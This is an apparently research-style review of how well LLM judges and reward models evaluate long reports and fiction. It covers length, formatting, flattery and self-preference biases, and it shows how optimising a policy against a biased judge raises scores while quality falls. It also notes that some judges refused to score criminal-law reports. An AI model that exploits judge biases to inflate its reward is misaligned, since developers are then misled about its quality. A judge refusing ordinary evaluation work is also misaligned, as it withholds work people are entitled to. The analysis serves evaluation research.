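For example, GPT-4o-mini with the plain prompt had a tau-b of 0.29 on RealDeepResearch, so it ordered more pairs correctly than incorrectly, even though its accuracy was only 35%, lower than guessing would give. If the experts never tied, these two figures imply that it left about half the pairs tied or unscored and ordered 65% to 70% of the rest correctly.

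A judge's failure to return a judgment also counts as an error. Some judges refused to score reports that discussed criminal law, and some prompts were too long for the judge to process. To rank the scientific surveys, a judge must read four at once, which together average about 115,000 tokens before any reference is added.

For the reasoning analyses, the baseline depends on how many answers are correct. If 60% were wrong, a judge that rejected every answer would score 60%. The overall average therefore mixes poor judgement with ties and failures, and probably understates how often the judges can rank two reports correctly.

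### Where rubrics and references helped

The table shows the accuracy of each kind of prompt, averaged over the eight judges. The creative-writing set has no references.

| Texts | Plain | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports, Chinese | 55% | 71% | 63% | 70% |
| Research reports, Chinese and English | 42% | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| Scientific surveys, structure | 55% | 62% | 61% | 49% |
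| Scientific surveys, content | 58% | 49% | 54% | 53% |
| Creative writing | 58% | 58% | – | – |
| Long reasoning analyses | 55% | 55% | 82% | 78% |
| Medical systematic reviews | 52% | 48% | 50% | 50% |

Rubrics helped most with the Chinese reports, where accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, close to what another expert might achieve. These reports come from DeepResearch Bench, where experts agreed with each other 68.4% of the time. At that rate, one expert would match the combined verdict of three others about 74% of the time if their mistakes were independent. However, average tau-b rose only from 0.28 to 0.33, while an accuracy of 71% would give 0.42 if there were no ties. The two measures are not very consistent, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

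The rubric may have helped by specifying which qualities to score, without making the judges any better at detecting them. But with the rubric, accuracy on the content of surveys fell by 9 points.

References helped most with the reasoning analyses, where the judge can compare one final answer with another, unlike in reports and stories. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on these analyses even with the plain prompt, probably because it could often work out the answer itself. Without the reasoning analyses and the creative writing, the averages are 52.2% for the plain prompt, 54.1% with a reference, 55.5% with a rubric and 53.7% with both. The overall advantage of references over rubrics therefore comes from those two kinds of text, which least resemble a research report.

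On the medical reviews, no addition improved the average. The set has only 90 comparisons, though, so differences of a few points mean little.

A more capable model was not always a better judge. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.2 averaged 46%, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B averaged 55% with its reasoning mode off. Turning reasoning on lowered Qwen3-32B's average over all four prompts from 57.6% to 52.5%, although it improved the model's results on RealDeepResearch and creative writing.

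### Does accuracy fall as texts get longer?

Chen and colleagues sorted each set by length, divided it into quarters and measured the accuracy of four of the stronger judges in each quarter. Accuracy generally fell as the texts grew longer on RealDeepResearch, the surveys and the reasoning analyses. On the Chinese reports it peaked in the second quarter. Accuracy did not fall on creative writing, where some judges did better on longer pieces, and the medical reviews showed no clear pattern.

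Texts of different lengths differ in other ways too. Longer reasoning analyses may concern harder problems, for example, which would lower accuracy at any length. Each quarter also contains only 79 reasoning analyses.

*Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tested more than 20 reward models, comes closer to separating these causes. It included a "needle in a haystack" test of whether a model's performance depends on where in the text an error appears. Performance varied with the error's position and the text's length, and the pattern differed between models that only output a score and models that generate a written judgement. The same error could therefore lower a report's score more in one section than in another. According to Chen and colleagues, the benchmark's texts average about 3,000 tokens and LLM judges produced most of its preference labels, so its general results partly measure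 agreement with other models.

### When the order decides the verdict

For creative writing, the judges saw each of 263 pairs twice, with the order of the texts swapped the second time. A judge that picks the text in the same position both times has reversed its verdict. A judge guessing at random would reverse its verdict on half the pairs.

Chen and colleagues average accuracy over the two orders, so each pair on which a judge reversed its verdict contributes one right answer and one wrong one. We can therefore calculate how often each judge was right on the pairs where it kept its verdict, shown in the last column.

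| Judge, plain prompt | Verdict reversed | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, verdict kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 56% | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 16.0% | 62% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 59% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 21.3% | 64% | 68% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 59% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 53% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 51% | 55% |

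Kimi-K2.6 was the most consistent judge, but its consistent verdicts were only slightly more accurate than chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on most pairs when the order was swapped, but it was right on 72 of the 100 pairs where its verdict stayed the same. A developer who checks only for position bias would choose Kimi-K2.6, even though Qwen3-32B matches the annotators better on every accuracy measure in the table. Reversals were also common on the medical reviews, at rates from 21.1% to 55.6%.

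### A long report that missed the question

In one LongJudgeBench case, a user asked how to use Gaussian, a computational chemistry program, to simulate an external electric field for a catalyst whose molecules could be facing in any direction. This is difficult because the simulation needs a field direction, but the field's direction relative to the molecule is unknown.

The report was about 12,000 tokens long. It explained Gaussian's commands for electric fields at length and discussed another program, VASP, but gave only a few sentences to the problem of orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. Chen and colleagues conclude that the judge gave the report a high score for its broad coverage rather than for answering the question.

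In a second case, a user asked how Anthropic had implemented Streamable HTTP, a recently released protocol. The 14,000-token report mainly described a different kind of streaming, used in Anthropic's Messages API. Qwen3-Max treated the two as the same thing, apparently because it lacked the knowledge to tell them apart, and gave the report 8.85, compared with a human score of 5.37.

A judge that gives every report 3 extra points still ranks them in the right order, so the gaps of more than 3 points do not prove that Qwen3-Max would rank these reports too high. The error matters for training if Qwen3-Max gives a shorter report that deals with the orientation problem less than 9.26. Chen and colleagues' explanation suggests that it might, because such a report would cover fewer topics.

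### Reddit votes and trained readers

For fiction, the result depends heavily on where the human verdicts come from. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used votes from a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts. It paired stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with more upvotes as better. Every story had at least 10 upvotes, and *LitBench* dropped pairs with similar totals. The winning story also had to be the newer one, so its lead couldn't come from having been online longer. *LitBench* also removed pairs until the longer story won about as often as it lost.

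The test set contains 2,480 pairs of stories, and the stories average only 550 words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best off-the-shelf judge, matching the votes on 73% of pairs, while small open models scored between 58% and 66%. Two kinds of reward model trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%. When Fein and colleagues trained a model to write out its reasoning before choosing, it scored lower, at 72%.

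Upvotes measure popularity with one community, and Fein and colleagues acknowledge that humour, timing and an author's reputation can affect them. Accuracy also fell well below 78% on stories by language models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and a trained reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Crowd workers preferred the story ranked best only 56.4% of the time, though the best and worst of 64 should be easy to tell apart. On five outside collections, mostly of edited or AI-written text, the reward model's accuracy was between 47% and 54% on four and 67% on the other. One of the four was based on *Art or Artifice?*, in which experts gave the verdicts. A developer who used this reward model to train a story writer would be relying on it to judge AI-written stories, the kind of text on which it is least accurate.

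*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, the source of LongJudgeBench's creative writing. It covers 51 kinds of writing, from poems to product reviews. Twenty language models wrote five responses to each request, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of them for bad grammar, factual problems or ignoring the request. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training then scored the responses from 0 to 3 for creative quality. Ying and colleagues kept a pair of responses only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better and the scores differed by at least one point. This left 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

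Fourteen LLM judges matched the annotators on 53.9% of pairs on average, which Ying and colleagues call indistinguishable from chance. That description is too strong for individual judges. Doubao-1.5-Pro matched the annotators on 68.7% of English pairs, and OpenAI's o3 on only 42.0% of Chinese pairs. With this many pairs, chance alone would almost never produce either result. On the Chinese pairs, o3 systematically tended to choose the texts that annotators rated lower. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 judges chose the lower-rated text more often than not, although their percentages are consistent with a set of only about 23 scripts.

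The reward models also varied. In their summary, Ying and colleagues report 81.8% for reward models that reason before judging, but only one of the three reached that figure, and only in English. It scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two scored between 50% and 63%. The four reward models that only output a score averaged 52.7%. Two of those four have nearly identical English results in every genre, which may be an error in the table.

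Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. Judges that favoured longer texts should have benefited from this difference, so their poor results are even more surprising.

The two benchmarks differ in too many ways for us to explain the gap between 73% and 53.9% with confidence. One possible reason is that popular Reddit stories often have a clever twist or a joke that a judge can easily recognise. Fein and colleagues also chose their judging prompt from several candidates, some of which were direct requests to predict upvotes. Both benchmarks leave out close pairs, which makes judging easier.

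### Humans and judges with the same reference

The comparison in *LFQA-E* is fairer because the people and the models worked under similar conditions. Both compared two answers to a question with an expert-checked reference, and both could declare a tie. Three people with doctorates, who had not produced the original labels, matched those labels on 79.9% of pairs. The best of the 17 automatic methods, OpenAI's o1-mini, matched them on 60.9%. Always picking the longer answer scored 47.7%.

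Ties account for some of the 19-point gap. The LLM judges recognised at most 14.6% of the pairs that people rated as ties, while choosing at random among the three options would identify a third of them. The answers are also far shorter than a report, the pairs are close by design, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, people were much better at using the reference, so giving an LLM judge an expert answer may not be enough to make it judge like an expert.

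### Can judges find the poor texts?

A developer may care more about catching bad reports than about picking the better of two good ones. Accuracy is a misleading measure of this when bad reports are rare, because a judge that approves everything still scores well.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are poor, and recall is the share of poor texts that the judge flags. The texts were short summaries of news articles, which developers of summarisation systems had rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Li and colleagues counted an average of 3 or below as poor.

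| Quality | Share rated poor | Crowd workers: precision, recall | GPT-4: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 41% | 46%, 22% | 79%, 48% |
| Consistency with the article | 10% | 8%, 17% | 65%, 71% |
| Fluency | 7% | 9%, 30% | 52%, 43% |
| Relevance | 21% | 24%, 17% | 44%, 69% |

Flagging summaries at random would give a precision equal to the share rated poor. The crowd workers barely beat that on coherence, fluency and relevance, and did slightly worse on consistency. GPT-4 did much better on all four, but it missed over half of the incoherent summaries, and more than half of those it flagged as irrelevant were acceptable to the developers. Some of the smaller models did worse than the crowd on at least one quality.

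Averaging the scores of GPT-4, Claude and Llama 3 70B helped slightly. On coherence, it raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, here averaged over acceptable and poor summaries) from 0.74 for the best of the three to 0.76. Averaging three weaker models lowered F1 from 0.70 to 0.63, so the benefit of averaging depends on how good the models are.

Li and colleagues also found that judges mix up qualities they are asked to rate separately. Some gave a summary a lower coherence rating because it contradicted the article, although the developers found it coherent. Li and colleagues suggest that asking for one overall rating may work better than asking about fixed qualities. But rubrics improved judging on LongJudgeBench's research reports, which suggests the opposite, and those reports are much closer to what a developer of research systems needs to judge.

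### One report or a whole system?

Chen and colleagues calculate accuracy within each task, so their 56.4% measures how well a judge compares individual texts. A judge with that accuracy could still rank systems fairly well. Suppose system X writes a better report than system Y on 70% of questions, and a judge picks the better report 56% of the time, regardless of which system wrote it. X then wins 52.4% of the judge's comparisons. The judge would rank X above Y about 75% of the time with 200 questions, and about 98% of the time with 2,000.

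This is why the ScholarQA-CS2 benchmark ranked systems better than it ranked reports, and why a high correlation should be reported along with what it compares. *EssayBench*, a test of Chinese essay writing, scores each genre by its own criteria and achieves a Spearman correlation with human judgements of up to 0.816. (Spearman's correlation, like Kendall's tau, measures how closely two rankings agree.) That would be impressive for individual essays, but much less so for the average scores of the benchmark's 15 models. The best average on LongJudgeBench, calculated within tasks, was 0.56.

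A judge's random mistakes do not average out in best-of-n sampling, because each choice is made separately. In reinforcement learning, they partly cancel over many updates. Mistakes that always favour the same kind of text do not cancel in training or on a leaderboard. If a judge regularly rewards broad coverage over a direct answer, as Qwen3-Max did in the chemistry case, a system that writes long general reports will rank too high, however many questions the benchmark contains.

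## Do length and style sway LLM judges?

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues ran an early test of whether LLM judges reward padding. They chose 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and placed the reworded list above the original, so a five-item list grew to ten items. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in only 2. All three judges correctly declared a tie when they compared an answer with itself.

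It is easy to notice that a short answer contains the same list twice, so GPT-4's result does not show that the problem is nearly solved. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) had debaters write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the debaters' ratings rose with the word count, and the researchers report that judges favoured longer arguments even when these were worse. Padding still works on some newer judges. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text, and a wordier version of the same answer swayed them more than a change of order did.

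*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates bias from error. It defines a judge as biased if its verdict changes when something irrelevant to the task changes but the quality of the texts does not. A judge that overlooks a wrong fact has made an error, which more knowledge might prevent. Padding can cause either. GPT-3.5 may have favored longer answers, or it may have mistaken the reworded items for five new points. That mistake is easier to make in a report of 10,000 tokens, where a repeated point can appear many pages after the original.

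### Taking length out of a win rate

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 mostly simple instructions. A model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, then estimates the probability that the model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that simply asking a model for longer or shorter answers can change its win rate. Telling the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50.0% to 64.3%, while telling it to be as concise as possible lowered the win rate to 22.9%.

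Their correction fits a logistic model to the judge's verdicts:

P(model beats baseline) = sigmoid(model term + length term + prompt term)

The model term measures how much better or worse the model is in general, and the prompt term adjusts for the difficulty of each instruction. The length term is

φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the differences)

where φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choices between these two models. The tanh function flattens out, so a lead of one standard deviation adds 0.76φ and a lead of two adds only 0.96φ. Once the model is fitted, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all the instructions.

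If the model term is 0.2, the length term is 0.6 and the prompt term is 0, the sum is 0.8, which gives a win rate of 69%. Without the length term, the sum is 0.2 and the win rate is 55%. The model still beats the baseline, but 14 of the 19 percentage points above 50% came from length.

After the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% with the concise instruction to 51.6% with the detailed one. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places on the leaderboard. The largest falls were among open models trained with RLHF, as we would expect if their developers had been optimising for a judge that scores longer answers higher.

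The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models closer to Chatbot Arena's, raising the Spearman correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for this improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07). If the improvement is real, length influenced GPT-4 Turbo's judgments more than those of Arena's voters, who also tended to choose longer answers.

### What the length correction assumes

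Like Arena's style control, the correction can penalise thoroughness, because it treats the whole effect of length as bias. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that they assume users want to compare the two models as if their answers were equally long. That assumption is often wrong for research reports, because a reader may need the extra material.

The correction must also predict the result at equal length, even for a model that rarely writes answers as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues show how someone could exploit this. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers lost and the full-length ones won, so the regression attributed the losses to length. The win rate was 3.7% without the correction and 25.9% with it. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the corrected figure to 12.2%.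 A simpler method, which averages the win rates on longer and shorter answers separately, was much easier to exploit, with a gain of about 41 points.

Without the length term, the corrected formula depends only on the model and the prompt, so it would give the same prediction for eight reports by one policy on the same query. That is fine for a leaderboard but useless for GRPO, which relies on differences between the eight scores. A developer could instead subtract the estimated length term from the judge's verdict on each report. Dubois and colleagues suggest using their correction in RLHF but did not test it.

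### Padding or completeness?

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) separates a preference for longer answers from a preference for more complete ones by using two sets of answer pairs. In 50 expansion pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash lengthened a short answer without adding facts, from 64 words to 178 on average. In 25 truncation pairs, a program cut a full answer of about 485 words to roughly 40% of its length.

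A judge biased towards length should choose the longer text in both sets. One that judges by content should choose the complete answer over the truncated one, but call the expansion pairs ties or lean towards the shorter text. The expansion pairs therefore distinguish the two kinds of judge, and the truncation pairs check that a judge that doesn't reward padding still recognises missing content.

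Soumik's bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses the text with the feature, minus the share in which it chooses the other text. Ties count as zero. A judge that never calls a tie and chooses the longer text 70% of the time scores +0.40. The style scores in the table come from pairs with the same content, one version in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type.

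| Judge | Longer over shorter | Complete over truncated | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

Soumik concludes that the first three judges favour longer answers, that Claude Sonnet 4 prefers concise ones and that GPT-4o is neutral. With 50 pairs, the standard error of a score can be as high as 0.14, so Claude's score of −0.12 may not reflect a real preference.

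The scores for the other three judges may also overstate how much they favor padding. In 16 of the 50 expansion pairs, the supposedly expanded answer was shorter than the original. Soumik counts choosing the original in those pairs as a preference for length, although the original may have been more complete. A judge that called all 34 real expansions ties and chose the original in the other 16 pairs would score +0.32 without favoring padding at all. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored less than that, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama scored only somewhat more.

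### Are headings and lists a bias?

Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown. Style bias was much larger than length bias for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude. Llama's scores for the two biases were nearly equal, so Soumik is wrong to describe style bias as larger for every judge.

The judges' preference for markdown depended on the subject. On factual questions, scores ranged from +0.40 for GPT-4o to +1.00 for Claude, meaning Claude chose markdown every time. On creative writing, Claude had no net preference (0.00) and GPT-4o preferred plain prose (−0.45). GPT-4o's average of +0.10 combines these opposite preferences. Research reports are more like the factual answers, so formatting is probably more likely to sway judges of reports than judges of stories.

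Clear headings may make a technical answer more useful. To check this, Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs, with the markdown displayed as formatted text. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and between 73% and 97% for the other four judges. There were only two readers, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, so their preference is close to chance.

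A larger group of readers liked structure much more. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in whether they used a list. They compared the majority verdicts with those of four reward models and three LLM judges. Overall, the models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs. The reward models chose it about as often as people did and disagreed with the majority human verdict on about 15% of pairs.

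The two human tests used different questions, kinds of formatting and readers, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. But they leave it uncertain whether a preference for lists is a bias or a taste that judges share with their users. The reward models could have learned this preference from people. In a sample of their training data, human raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers had one.

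If LLM judges give formatting more weight than readers do, close comparisons between models become unreliable. Bharadwaj and colleagues warn that biased judges can distort a benchmark's conclusions, citing Feuer and colleagues' *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024).

### Jargon, flattery and vague claims

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four other features in the same way: length, jargon, flattery (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness. To make each pair, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The model had rewritten both texts, so any side effects of rewriting should be similar.

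The jargon-heavy version of a sentence about exercise and blood pressure says that activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". The vague version of an answer about how exercise reduces visceral fat is a list of claims that exercise helps with weight, supports health and improves well-being.

Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. LLM judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

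The gap between how often people and models choose the flattering answer is better evidence of bias than how often they disagree. If people are evenly split on flattery, a judge that ignored it and guessed would still disagree with them half the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues let people declare a tie, which they counted as not preferring the exaggerated version, but made the models choose. This widens the gap somewhat.

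Averaged over the five features, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive for models, but the correlations also differ in sign, which means people tended to slightly prefer responses without the features.

The result for length is less clear. The models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, but in the published example, a reader could reasonably prefer the longer answer for its added details. The base answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol.

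The vagueness test is the most relevant to research reports. Its questions were about language technology, and people wrote 78 of them for a collection on research writing. The answers that exaggerated vagueness covered many points superficially, much like the broad chemistry report that Qwen3-Max scored highly in LongJudgeBench. But Bharadwaj and colleagues tested short answers to single questions, and a judge may weigh breadth differently in a report meant to survey a field.

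### Better agreement without less bias

Soumik also tried to make the five judges more reliable. One method showed each pair in both orders and declared a tie if the verdicts differed. Others gave the judge a rubric or made it reason step by step before choosing. A combined method used all of these. The table compares the plain prompt with the combined method on 400 pairs of MT-Bench chat answers that have human verdicts. It also gives each judge's length score from the expansion pairs.

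| Judge | Agreement with people | Ties declared | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% → 71.0% | 4% → 16% | +0.24 → +0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 69.5% | 24% → 12% | −0.12 → +0.14 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% → 69.5% | 4% → 20% | +0.44 → +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 65.7% | 4% → 21% | −0.04 → +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 65.5% | 3% → 16% | +0.40 → +0.32 |

The gains for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude are too large to be chance. But the three judges whose agreement improved most also moved towards longer texts, and Claude's preference for markdown rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. The combined method therefore made them agree with people more but didn't reduce their bias.

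Ties explain part of the improvement. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, but the plain Flash and Llama judges almost never did, so they could match almost none of those verdicts. With the combined method, they called more ties. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal, extra ties can only lower accuracy. Llama's agreement there fell from 66.5% to 53.5%.

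Step-by-step reasoning alone worked better on LLMBar, raising Claude's agreement from 74% to 87%. It also reduced Claude's style score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. But the same prompt raised GPT-4o's length score from −0.04 to +0.26, so a method that weakens one preference may strengthen another.

The trial also qualifies one of Soumik's main findings, that position bias is now negligible (0.04 or less). He measured it with pairs of identical answers, a test that even the 2023 judges passed by declaring ties. On real pairs, GPT-4o's ties rose from 4% to 21% when it had to give the same verdict in both orders. Some of that increase is random variation between two runs, but order evidently still affects close decisions, as it did for the creative writing in LongJudgeBench.

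### Do judges prefer their own writing?

Self-preference is harder to measure than length bias because two models' answers differ in many ways at once. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues could not tell whether self-preference existed.

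A strong model may prefer its own text because that text is better, rather than out of bias. To rule this out, earlier work described in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) used tasks with checkable answers. If a judge picks its own wrong solution over another model's correct one, quality cannot be the reason. Reports and stories have no such answers, so researchers have to estimate quality from other verdicts, which may be biased too.

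Some judges also give higher scores than others overall. Dubois and colleagues had three judges score models against the same GPT-4 Turbo baseline. Mistral Large gave the three other models win rates 4 to 10 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, and gave itself one about 13 points higher (45.5% versus 32.7%). Only the part of that 13-point gap that exceeds the increase for the other models could be self-preference. All three judges ranked the models in the same order.

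One explanation for self-preference is familiarity. Language models assign a probability to each token in a text, and perplexity measures how badly they predict it:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the tokens)

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token one tenth, the perplexity is 10. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that nearly all the judges it tested favoured texts with lower perplexity, whether or not they had written them. On this account, a judge favours its own text because the text is predictable to it, rather than because it wrote the text.

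Later results suggest that familiarity is at most part of the explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared texts with similarly low perplexity, using a ratio that exceeds 1 when a judge favours its own text. The ratio was 1.48 for programming tasks but only 1.03 for medical answers. Self-preference was stronger when the judge recognised a text as its own, and it grew with answer length in both the programming and medical sets. That would be worrying for reports if the trend continues at 10,000 tokens.

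*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and a judge's preferences when the two answers were in different languages. So perplexity explained at most about 16% of the variation in those preferences, and the judge still tended to favour English when perplexity was equal.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) questions whether there is much self-preference to explain. In its first experiment, judges rated selections that they or other models had made, so there was no writing style to recognise. They scored their own selections higher, but the difference was not significant after the researchers controlled for selection quality and each judge's severity. In a second experiment, labels naming the author changed the scores of identical texts. Hiding the author's name is therefore a sensible precaution, although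 it would not stop a judge from recognising a familiar style.

The two explanations imply different harms in training. A fixed bonus for the policy's writing cancels out in GRPO, because every report in the group receives it. If the judge prefers predictable text, the most conventional report in the group gets a higher advantage, and training would push the policy towards conventional writing. A fixed bonus does distort a leaderboard, because it raises the rank of the judge's own model.

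### A taste for literary nonsense

Some LLM judges' tastes in fiction fit poorly with a preference for predictable text. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich gave OpenAI's models variations on a plain scene in which a man walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He added words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and repeatedly asked the models to rate the literary quality out of 10.

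The most extreme versions were almost meaningless. One began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and still received a high score. Heilig found the effect in models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, with reasoning on or off. When he added nonsense to arguments, the models sometimes rated them higher and sometimes lower.

The trick resembles the BABEL essays that fooled e-rater, but unlike e-rater, these models can usually explain what a sentence means. Heilig also noticed that after he published a similar test in August 2025, GPT began to call some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He suspects that OpenAI taught the model to recognise them. If so, retesting with the published phrases would underestimate the problem.

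The work has not been peer reviewed and does not seem to have been independently replicated. In a related test, *What is Good?* (2026) damaged literary passages and had an LLM score them again. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the score by only 0.41 points on average, with a spread of 0.46, while damaging the structure lowered it by 2.8 and removing the author's voice lowered it by 2.3. Fancy words therefore had little effect on the model's scores when the passage was good to begin with.

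That result is compatible with Heilig's, because his additions changed the scene's imagery and tone as well as its vocabulary. GPT may have mistaken the strange imagery for a distinctive voice. Testing this would require nonsense written in a plain tone and sensible passages written in a tone as strange as that of Heilig's additions.

Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who was not involved, doubts that people are so different from LLM judges. Having people rate the same sentences would help settle this. Ideally the raters would include both trained writers and general readers, since their tastes diverged in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment. Even if some people are equally impressed, a judge used in training is easier to exploit, because a policy can try thousands of variations and keep whatever the judge scores well.

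## What happens when a model is optimised against a judge?

Selection and training both favour the texts with the highest scores. A text can get a very high score by being good, by having a feature the judge is biased towards, or by luck.

### Picking the best of 16 reports

A simple model separates these three causes:

S = Q + bL + e

Suppose a judge's score is S = Q + bL + e, where Q is the report's quality, L is a feature such as length, b is the strength of the judge's bias and e is random error. Let b be 1, and let Q, L and e be independent and follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their variances add up, so the score has a variance of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.732. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-16 sampling raises the score by an average of 1.766 × 1.732, or 3.06. Q, L and e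 each contribute a third of the variance and therefore a third of the gain, so quality rises by only 1.02.

The selected report is better than average, so selection is still worthwhile here. But part of its high score comes from its extra length and from luck, so the score overstates the improvement by a factor of three. Even a fairly good judge can exaggerate progress this much. This one would pick the better of two random reports about 70% of the time, slightly more often than the best judge on LongJudgeBench matched the experts.

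Now suppose that the feature makes reports worse, as padding does. Quality becomes Q = Q₀ − L, where Q₀ is the quality of everything else in the report. Let b be 3, so that the judge's bias outweighs the harm:

S = Q₀ − L + 3L + e = Q₀ + 2L + e

The variance is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, so the standard deviation is 2.449 and the score rises by 1.766 × 2.449 = 4.33. Q₀ accounts for one sixth of that gain, or 0.72. The term 2L accounts for four sixths, or 2.88, so L itself rises by 1.44. Quality therefore changes by 0.72 − 1.44 = −0.72.

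With the second judge, the score rises by more than it did with the first, yet the reports get worse. A developer who sees only the score would think the second judge had worked better. Under these assumptions, best-of-n sampling lowers quality whenever b is above 2. Testing the second judge against experts would reveal the problem, because the judge would pick the better of two reports only 41% of the time.

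More selection enlarges both effects. The highest-scoring of 1,000 reports gains 1.87 in quality with the first judge and loses 1.32 with the second. Over-optimisation, where quality first rises and then falls, requires the relationship between score and quality to change during optimisation. For example, extra length might add useful detail at first and repetition later, while the judge rewards both. Such a judge could pass a test on the policy's early reports but fail one on its later reports.

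### Quality that rises and then falls

Tracking true quality throughout a training run would take a very large number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a gold judge, an evaluator whose judgements an experiment treats as the truth. Their gold judge, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary instructions. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels, then optimised a policy against the smaller models and checked its answers with the gold judge.

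At first both scores rose. Later the small model's score kept rising while the gold score levelled off and fell. The curves depend on how far the policy has moved from its starting point, which the researchers measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gain in gold score is

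best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks when d is α / 2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of 16 answers raises the gold score by 0.90, already close to the maximum gain of 1.00 reached with about 150 answers. With 22,000 answers, the gain falls to 0.75.

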